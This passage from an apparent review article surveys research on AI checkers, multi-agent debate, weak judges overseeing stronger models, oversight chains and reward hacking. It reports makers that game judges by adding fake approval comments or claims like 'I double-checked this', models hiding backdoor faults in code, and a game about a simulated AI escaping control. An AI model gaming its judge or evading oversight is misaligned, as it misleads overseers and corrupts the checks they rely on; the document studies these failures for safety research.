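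Slightly changing the input has had equally mixed results with ordinary software. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail. The chance that the program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

Keeping the two sides apart can also create problems. Airbus used differently designed software in its A320 airliner, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. An AI checker that sees only the finished code may similarly confirm that the code works without noticing that the user asked for something else.

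## Whether a checker is worth its cost in computation

Each checker also adds model calls. A system that makes ten calls may beat one that makes a single call simply because it uses more computation. Rajasekaran's harness, for example, cost over 20 times as much as the single agent it beat.

A fair test compares a model and its checker with a single model given the same total amount of computation. The single model can think for longer before it answers, or answer several times and take the most common answer, which is called self-consistency. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time.

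### Discussion against voting

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (November 2026) audited nine published studies of systems with several AI agents. The audit counts a gain for the agents only if they beat a single model that had at least as much computation. It rules out a gain if a single model with no more computation did as well.

In 123 of the comparisons, several agents had beaten one answer from one model. When the audit compared them with repeated sampling instead, 53 of these advantages disappeared, although most of the 53 had been small enough to be chance. Across all comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the agents were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the single model. That average describes only these nine studies, six of which were themselves sceptical audits and one of which supplied over a third of the configurations. In the two studies that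 matched a specific resource, the deficit was only 1.2 points.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), one of the nine studies, shows how a vote can account for the apparent benefit of discussion. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, then discussed their answers. Averaged over the two models tested, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and two rounds of discussion raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote among the five initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, without the ten additional responses per question that the discussion required.

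Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each agent shifts its belief towards the answers it reads. Some agents drop a wrong answer and others drop a right one. In the model these changes cancel out, so an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, a property that makes the process a martingale. The agents' measured accuracy was also roughly flat.

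The researchers then used the answer key to lock in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it. After five rounds, one model's average accuracy reached 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. The key acted as a checker that never accepted a wrong answer, and a real system would need another source for such a checker.

### What agents can learn from one another

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a more general reason why discussion may not help. Let *Y* be the right answer, *S* the evidence that every agent sees, and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the evidence that only one agent sees. *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then:

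if *I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *S*) = 0, then *I*(*Y*; everything the agents write | *S*) = 0

The agents build their messages from the evidence, earlier messages and random choices, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence does. If every agent has the same prompt, no agent has private evidence, so discussion adds no information.

A checker can still add computation. Someone can know all the premises of a proof and need many steps to reach the conclusion, and a model may likewise get more out of a prompt by working on it longer. Having a single model think longer or taking a vote among several answers also adds computation, and the theorem doesn't show which method uses it best.

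*PACE* includes an experiment on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Five copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model discussed each question for three rounds, using about 19,600 tokens, and were right 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 separate answers used about 14,000 tokens and was right 58.1% of the time. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but discussion also made agreement less trustworthy. The five copies were unanimous but wrong on 16.4% of questions after discussion, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

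Discussion should have an advantage when each agent holds different evidence. In another test, all five agents received clues that favoured a wrong answer, but each received only some of the clues that favoured the right one. After discussion, they reached the right answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among 30 answers based on the same partial views. Both results were below the 25% expected from random guessing, and agents that received irrelevant messages from other questions scored 24.8%. The agents rarely shared all their private clues. A single model call given all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.

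A checker could also improve a discussion by filtering the changes that agents make to their answers. Suppose the agents are right on 80 of 100 questions, and a round of discussion fixes 20% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones. The round gains 4 correct answers and loses 8. If a checker lets through 90% of the good changes, the discussion breaks even when the checker lets through 45% of the bad ones, and comes out ahead when it lets through fewer. For a fair comparison, the single model must have the same checker, because it could use the checker to choose among its own attempts.

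### Two definitions of an equal budget

Two other studies in the audit reached opposite conclusions in spring 2026. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single models with five kinds of multi-agent system on questions that required linking several facts. Each had the same limit on thinking tokens, the units of text a model writes while reasoning. With 1,000 thinking tokens, single models averaged 41.8% correct and the best kind of multi-agent system averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the scores were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%.

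Tran and Kiela argue that information gets lost when one agent passes a message to the next, because the second can't recover what the message left out. But groups of agents did better than the single model when the limit was 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. One kind of group, whose agents worked through the question in steps, also beat the single model when the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens. Splitting up the work may therefore help when a model struggles to find what matters in its input.

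In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for groups of agents. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, allowing up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the best voting setup, 70.0% for the best discussion setup and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents, in which several models draft answers and later calls combine them. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the lead over voting is uncertain, although the researchers saw similar patterns in other tests.

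Differences between the models tested probably explain part of the disagreement. Most of the models Tran and Kiela tested had been trained to reason at length, so they could make good use of a lot of computation in a single call. Llama 3.1 had no such training, and voting stopped helping it after about ten answers, while a group could still make use of more computation.

The studies also measured computation differently. Tran and Kiela count only thinking tokens, which favours groups because it leaves out the computation used to read other agents' messages. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time, and with their formulas and hardware, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. The experiment in *PACE* counts both kinds of token equally, which makes discussion appear to use a lot of computation because it involves so much reading. By that measure, mixture-of-agents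 scored 7.2 points below voting on the same benchmark, though with the smaller Llama model. A developer comparing designs should therefore give each one the same amount of whichever resource is scarce, such as money or waiting time.

### Answering again or checking the answers

These studies mostly compare groups of peers that answer the same question, so they provide little evidence about a separate checker that only judges answers. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared such checkers with repeated sampling on the practical task of translating questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 questions, and its most common query was right 45.1% of the time.

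The study used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well different signals separated right queries from wrong ones. Agreement among the eight queries scored between 0.61 and 0.68, depending on whether Richardson compared their wording, structure or results. GPT-4o-mini, judging the query in a separate call, scored 0.72, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.77 and 0.78. Combining the two larger models raised the score to 0.82. Checking whether the query ran and returned rows did no better than chance, because wrong queries often run without errors.

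A better ranking is useful when a system can decline to answer. At one setting, the combined judges let the system answer 27% of the questions, with an error rate of 24% instead of 55%. Agreement among the samples couldn't identify any low-risk group of questions. But Richardson didn't give the two methods equal budgets or test more than eight samples. The stronger judges were also larger than the maker, so part of their advantage may come from being more capable rather than from being separate models.

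Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, did fix the budget. They used the same underlying model to solve problems and to check solutions, and measured the cost as:

cost = *S* × (1 + *λV*)

Here *S* is the number of solutions, *V* is the number of checks on each solution, and *λ* is the length of a check relative to a solution. If a check is twice as long as a solution, four solutions with 32 checks each take 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260 units of computation, enough to generate 260 solutions with no checks.

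On competition maths, a small Llama model trained to check solutions needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, checking needed four times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much to improve on it by 2.5%. Earlier work had made checking look efficient because it compared systems with equal numbers of solutions and ignored the computation used for the checks.

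Checking was more valuable on hard problems, where the right answer may appear only once or twice among many attempts and so would lose a vote. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, checking nearly doubled the best voting score but used 256 times as much computation. An untrained checker needed up to 16 times as much computation to match a trained one.

Singhi and colleagues then worked out how to divide a growing computing budget *C* between generating solutions and checking them. In their main experiment, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to *C*^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to *C*^0.39. At 16 times the budget, that means generating about five times as many solutions and checking each one about three times as often.

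Checks can be short. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes a checker that scores each solution without writing out its reasoning. On its own, the checker did worse than voting, but combining the two beat voting by up to 5.1% on the 2025 AIME for 2% more computation.

*CoBa* (2026) treats checking versus making another attempt as a separate choice for each problem. The next call should go to checking if the attempts include a right answer that the system fails to pick. If none of them is right, the system needs another attempt, because a checker can only select from the answers it is given.

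### Reviewers that run the code

A reviewer that runs a program or opens a source has evidence that the maker may not have seen, so the argument about shared evidence doesn't apply to it. Tran and Kiela explicitly exclude tools from their study. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents, using seven recent models.

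In the most independent designs, a separate critic started in a fresh context and could run the program but not edit it. In one case, an agent translated a program from the old business language COBOL into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL format had no room for one. After the agent fixed this, the program passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

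The researchers also tried self-checks in which the software refused to accept that the agent had finished and told it to keep working. The table compares these with the separate critic on two benchmarks, giving the range across the designs of each type:

| Design | Terminal-Bench: gain in points | Cost relative to no added check | SWE-bench Verified: gain in points | Cost relative to no added check |
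|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told to keep working | 2.1–6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1–6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic | 5.9–9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9–6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

The critic was also a cheaper model. Its input tokens cost a sixth as much as those of the most expensive maker models. On Terminal-Bench, using four critics instead of one raised accuracy by another 3.1 points and the total cost by a third.

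Zhang and colleagues didn't test what the maker could have done alone with the extra money. But 13% to 25% more money wouldn't pay for a second full attempt, so repeated sampling probably doesn't explain the gain, though longer thinking might.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of the full SWE-bench Verified set in one attempt. When the model made three attempts and picked the best itself, it solved 75.9% at 3.5 times the cost. Perfect selection among the three attempts would have raised this to 82.2%, so the extra attempts did produce more correct solutions, but the model was poor at identifying them.

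The researchers instead trained a small checker to score each step the agent proposed. The agent considered alternatives only when the score was low, which happened on 3.4% of steps. This raised the result to 77.2% with 1.09 times the original computation, whereas having MiniMax compare alternatives at every step used over three times as much and brought no gain. The improvement is small given each result's uncertainty of about a point. The 1.09 figure also excludes the computation for running the small checker and for training it, which relied on labels from GPT-5.6.

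How checks are organised can matter even when budgets are equal. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tests ways of checking artificial websites on which AI agents practise tasks. A coordinated set of checks, each aimed at the faults most likely to be present, raised the share of tasks that could be completed from 70.4% to 87.4%, using nearly as many tokens as a single checker.

A developer can also use the computation to run a better maker. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, no arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got more than 53% of the questions right. A single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model was right 64.3% of the time and took less computation than the largest of those arrangements. The quality of the drafts also mattered more than that of the model that combined them. In the best mixture-of-agents system, using the small model to combine the drafts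 lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, while using it to write them lowered accuracy to 52.9%.

More recent models show the same benefit from a stronger maker. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested four agent designs on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 improved every design, as did allowing more reasoning. The design with added verification used the most tokens in every setting.

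## Whether a weaker judge can check a stronger maker

If the maker is the best available model, any checker model other than a copy of it will be weaker. A weaker checker can still be useful if judging the work is easier than doing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compares judging with doing on difficult maths problems. Human annotators marked each step of three models' solutions as right or wrong, and each model then judged its own steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have had equal shares, so the models were catching some of their own errors. The paper suggests that checkers may not need to be as strong as makers, but in this test each model judged only its own work.

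But Zhou and colleagues found that strong makers also make errors that are harder to spot. A weak judge may therefore need help, which researchers have mostly sought from the strong models themselves, by having them argue, criticise or confer before the judge decides.

### Judges who couldn't see the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created weak judges by hiding information from them. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments, which included short quotations that software had checked against the story.

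Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy (which has no opposing debater) and 88% after debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time, respectively. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate.

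These judges lacked a document, and a debater could quote the decisive passage to them. But seeing more of a difficult proof may not help a judge who can't follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks, including maths, coding, logic and science questions, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

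Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, although giving the judge the text worked better still. Debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone when nothing was hidden.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that consultancy with an assigned answer is easy to beat, because the judge hears only the wrong side half the time and would do better hearing both. It proposes measuring how much more reward an agent earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. A method that makes the two answers equally convincing would score zero, however persuasive the agent was.

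Kenton and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison in which the model chose which answer to argue for. Without an opponent, the model convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### A critic as strong as the maker

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported a version of debate in which no model has to defend something it considers false. A strong model solves a problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, decides whether to agree with the solution. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the critic's reasons, then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

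The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions, giving both equal weight. Each score combines the share of those solutions the judge identified with the share of the judge's labels of that kind that were correct. A judge who approved everything when 61% of solutions were right would score 61% on accuracy but only 38% on macro-F1.

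The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 when debate replaced consultancy:

| Maker and critic | Judge | Task | Maker solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
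| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The range for the larger Qwen pairing comes from two wordings of the judge's instructions. The changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while its false rejection rate hardly changed.

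Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that improved and those that did not. In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the transcripts of correct verdicts they reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. Judges in the successful pairings did so in at least 78% of cases, with or without a critic.

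All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so a generation-verification gap wasn't enough to make debate useful. The critic also needed information the judge lacked. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain the whole difference.

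For a fixed maker, the useful part of this debate was an independent review, and a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. When the researchers left out the later rounds, in which the maker and critic answered each other, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. To test whether extra computation explained the improvement, the researchers also replaced the critic with a second consultant, and they report that this didn't close the gap on the programming problems.

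### Following the critic

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics in June 2026, and five of eight pairings then showed gains from debate. Some of the gains in mathematics came from avoiding the harm done by consultancy. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6% after debate and 68.2% after consultancy, but 75.0% when it saw only the solution, without anyone defending it. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate led consultancy by 15.5 points but the solution alone by only 4.9. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, debate led the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

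A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges approve more often. The researchers replied that plain accuracy also rose, by between 2.5 and 10.9 points in the five successful pairings. They also reported that the gains held on a measure that gives no credit for random guessing. The commenter thought the method was more like grading with added steps than adversarial debate, since the critic is free to agree with the maker.

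It's also unclear how much the judge contributes. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. The June update suggests that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check the solution themselves. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing scored 0.88 on a measure of how many solutions it labelled correctly when the critic was right, and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably also harder, which would explain some of the drop.

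A weak judge can therefore reach roughly the critic's level, but there is little sign that it can catch the critic's mistakes. It gives little protection to a developer who doesn't trust the critic, and one who does would lose little by using the critic's verdict directly. The critic in these tests was also the same model as the maker, and Jin and colleagues found with medical images that a model is more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's.

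Having two strong models propose rival answers worked much worse. Elasky and Nakasako tested this design and a maker-critic design on coding tasks and logic puzzles in February 2026. Across both designs, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. Showing the judge only the answers, without the arguments, worked as well as debate or better in nearly every condition.

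The worst failures came when both answers were wrong. On coding tasks, GPT-5-nano judged two solutions by the stronger GPT-5-mini. If both were wrong, its verdict was right 62% of the time after the makers defended their solutions separately, but only 11% after they debated. Elasky and Nakasako think that when the judge sees two makers confidently answering each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right. A critic that can simply call the solution wrong doesn't present the judge with that false choice. The May study also used stronger models and different problems, so the change of format may not account for all the improvement.

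### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for the true statement and the other for the false one. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. For example, someone who believed that no supersonic passenger aircraft had ever flown would probably get several of the questions on that subject wrong.

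Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance, though the judges became more confident. Only about a fifth of the study's 507 human judgments came from the debate condition. The rest came from consultancy, a test with related questions, and two kinds of group discussion.

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. The judges started below 50%, so the debate did more to correct their misconceptions than to make their verdicts reliable. Confidence gave some indication of which verdicts to trust, as the most confident 28% were right 75% of the time in the combined data from debate and group discussion. The accuracy of several people's combined verdicts, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate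 to 65.3% after it.

Model judges began with much higher accuracy, and debate had mixed effects on them:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the small Gemma model's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss was just short of significance, and the model lost a similar amount after consultancy.

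The models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, while Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments. That would fit Kenton and colleagues' results, where debate worked best with a moderate gap in ability between judge and debaters. But the human judges benefited although they presumably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5, and nobody varied the gap while holding everything else fixed. The questions were also about isolated facts. A judge reviewing a large program would have to follow many connected steps, which this experiment didn't test.

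The researchers also told some model judges to begin with a true or false belief and had them discuss the debate in panels. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three). In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models.

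### Cooperation instead of debate

Debaters who must defend a fixed answer can't concede when they discover they are wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets them change their answers. Two strong models first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and then a weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

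The researchers used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 19.6% without help. They reached 49.2% after debate, 57.0% after reading two independent explanations and 62.1% after the cooperative exchange. Most of cooperation's advantage over debate came from one pair of strong models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, cooperation beat debate by only 4.3 points.

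The researchers also varied the judge's ability, using only the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pair. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, while debate was better by 2.8 and 3.7 points for the two stronger groups. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments, whereas the weakest find an agreed answer easier to assess.

But the weak judges did very little assessing. When the strong models agreed, GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method therefore fails when the strong models settle on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. On these questions, always following the better model in each pair would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, slightly higher than the cooperative method's, though a developer would have to know which model was better. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method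 also relies on the strong models being honest.

### Chains of overseers

If a judge can oversee only a model slightly stronger than itself, a developer could try to oversee a much stronger model in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger model still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely this approach is to succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour or find the truth, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to defeat the Guard.

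They describe each player's strength with an Elo rating, a system developed for chess. The difference between two ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini has a 50% chance of winning. The chance falls to 24% if the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and to 9% if it is 400 points ahead. These ratings measure skill in a particular game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then estimated how much each player's skill at the game improves as its general rating rises. A Houdini 400 points ahead in general ability may have a much smaller advantage in a game that favours Guards.

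Oversight through a chain of models succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The developer wants to oversee a model that is 400 points stronger. With a single step, the Houdini is 100 points ahead in the game, and oversight succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard is 100 points ahead at each step and wins each one 64% of the time, so the chain succeeds 41% of the time. Dividing the gap into four steps makes each one easier but lowers the chain's chance of success to 33%. If the game favoured neither side, going from one step to two would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

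Engels and colleagues played four games with a range of models and calculated the best chain for overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
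| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% therefore shows very little successful oversight, and it doesn't mean debate would be the best way to find a hidden fault in a program.

How results change with the players' ability is more informative than the final percentages. In the main debate test, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained almost nothing, as expected when the two debaters are equally strong. In the coding game, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger Houdinis more often produced altered programs that passed the original tests but failed on a chosen input. Working faults from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones.

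The games are much simpler than real oversight. The faults were often obvious to people, and the models behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which answers people like. Most importantly, the researchers tested only single steps of oversight and calculated from them how a chain would perform. The calculation assumes that current trends continue and that each step is independent, but a mistake that passes from one overseer to the next could make a real chain less reliable.

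Outside these games too, a chain of ten links would fail about 40% of the time even if each link held 95% of the time. To make this calculation for code review, a developer would need to measure how often each model catches the next one's real faults. Those measurements could become outdated once the judge's verdicts start to shape the work. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found that using a weaker judge's scores to choose among Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions to ten coding problems made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this.

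## What happens when the maker is trained to satisfy the checker

Arcadia Alignment used its judge to choose among solutions the maker had already written. Reinforcement learning can instead use a judge's verdicts as the reward. The maker writes several answers to each question, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A high score has this effect even when the judge gave it by mistake.

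Suppose a judge accepts 10% of a maker's ordinary wrong answers, but 90% of wrong answers that include the claim "I double-checked this." At first, only 1 in 100 wrong answers includes the claim, so the judge's false acceptance rate is about 11%. Those answers earn high rewards, so training makes the claim more common. Once every wrong answer includes it, the rate is 90%, although the judge hasn't changed. This is reward hacking, in which the maker raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing better work.

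Testing the judge before training would have revealed the 11% but not the problem it caused. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a real case in which a small model for checking maths answers did well on fixed tests. After about 450 rounds of training the maker against it, the checker's scores for the maker's answers rose well above those given by GPT-4o, the researchers' outside reference. The maker's accuracy then fell and training collapsed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of creative writing, judges that reasoned before scoring were more accurate on fixed tests but often worse for training.

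### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, with rewards from judges that stayed the same throughout. The table shows how a maker with half a billion parameters did on 200 problems it hadn't practised on, before and after 150 training steps:

| Judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
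|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The accepted mistakes could be ordinary ones. The strongest judge accepted a solution in which a larger maker added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. The lack of improvement in the last row isn't necessarily due to the judge, because that row's maker didn't clearly improve even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. The larger maker improved by about 5 percentage points with the same reward.

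A third measurement, besides reward and accuracy, is how well the judge's verdicts agree with the truth. One way to express this is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. Later in training, the maker is no better at maths and still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 68 of those and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen to 0.95 and the MCC has dropped to 0.15.

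### Adding a critic to the training

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a maker of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style maths problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The maker started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

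Each round of debate went as follows:

1. The maker reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The maker's reward, *r*, is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

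If six of the eight verdicts accept the solution, the maker gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers compared this with training that left out the critic, and with training in which a program rewarded the maker for matching the correct answer:

| Source of the maker's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

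The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge instead of the correct answers. That percentage is rough because it depends on small differences and a single run that used the correct answers. The researchers also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates their confidence that the critic helped.

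The critic helped more after the peak. Without it, accuracy fell as training continued and the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate, even though the reward kept rising. With it, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The researchers used the correct answers to find each peak, but a developer who needs an AI judge usually has no such answers and wouldn't know when to stop training. The 72.6% therefore overstates what that developer could expect without a critic.

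### What the maker and critic learned

Without a critic, the maker learned to add comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the maker didn't learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts.

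The critic learned to point out steps that the maker had skipped or hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This mostly stopped the critic from dominating, but a limit of 100 words makes it harder to explain a subtle error.

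The same model acted as maker and critic, writing both the solutions and the critiques, and training updated one set of weights for both roles. Each role had its own context and private reasoning, but the reward set them against each other. The result therefore supports giving the checker a different incentive, but it isn't evidence for using a different model.

The reward also affected the critics' behavior more than their instructions did. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both groups ended up equally adversarial, and critics that had often conceded early in training rarely did so later.

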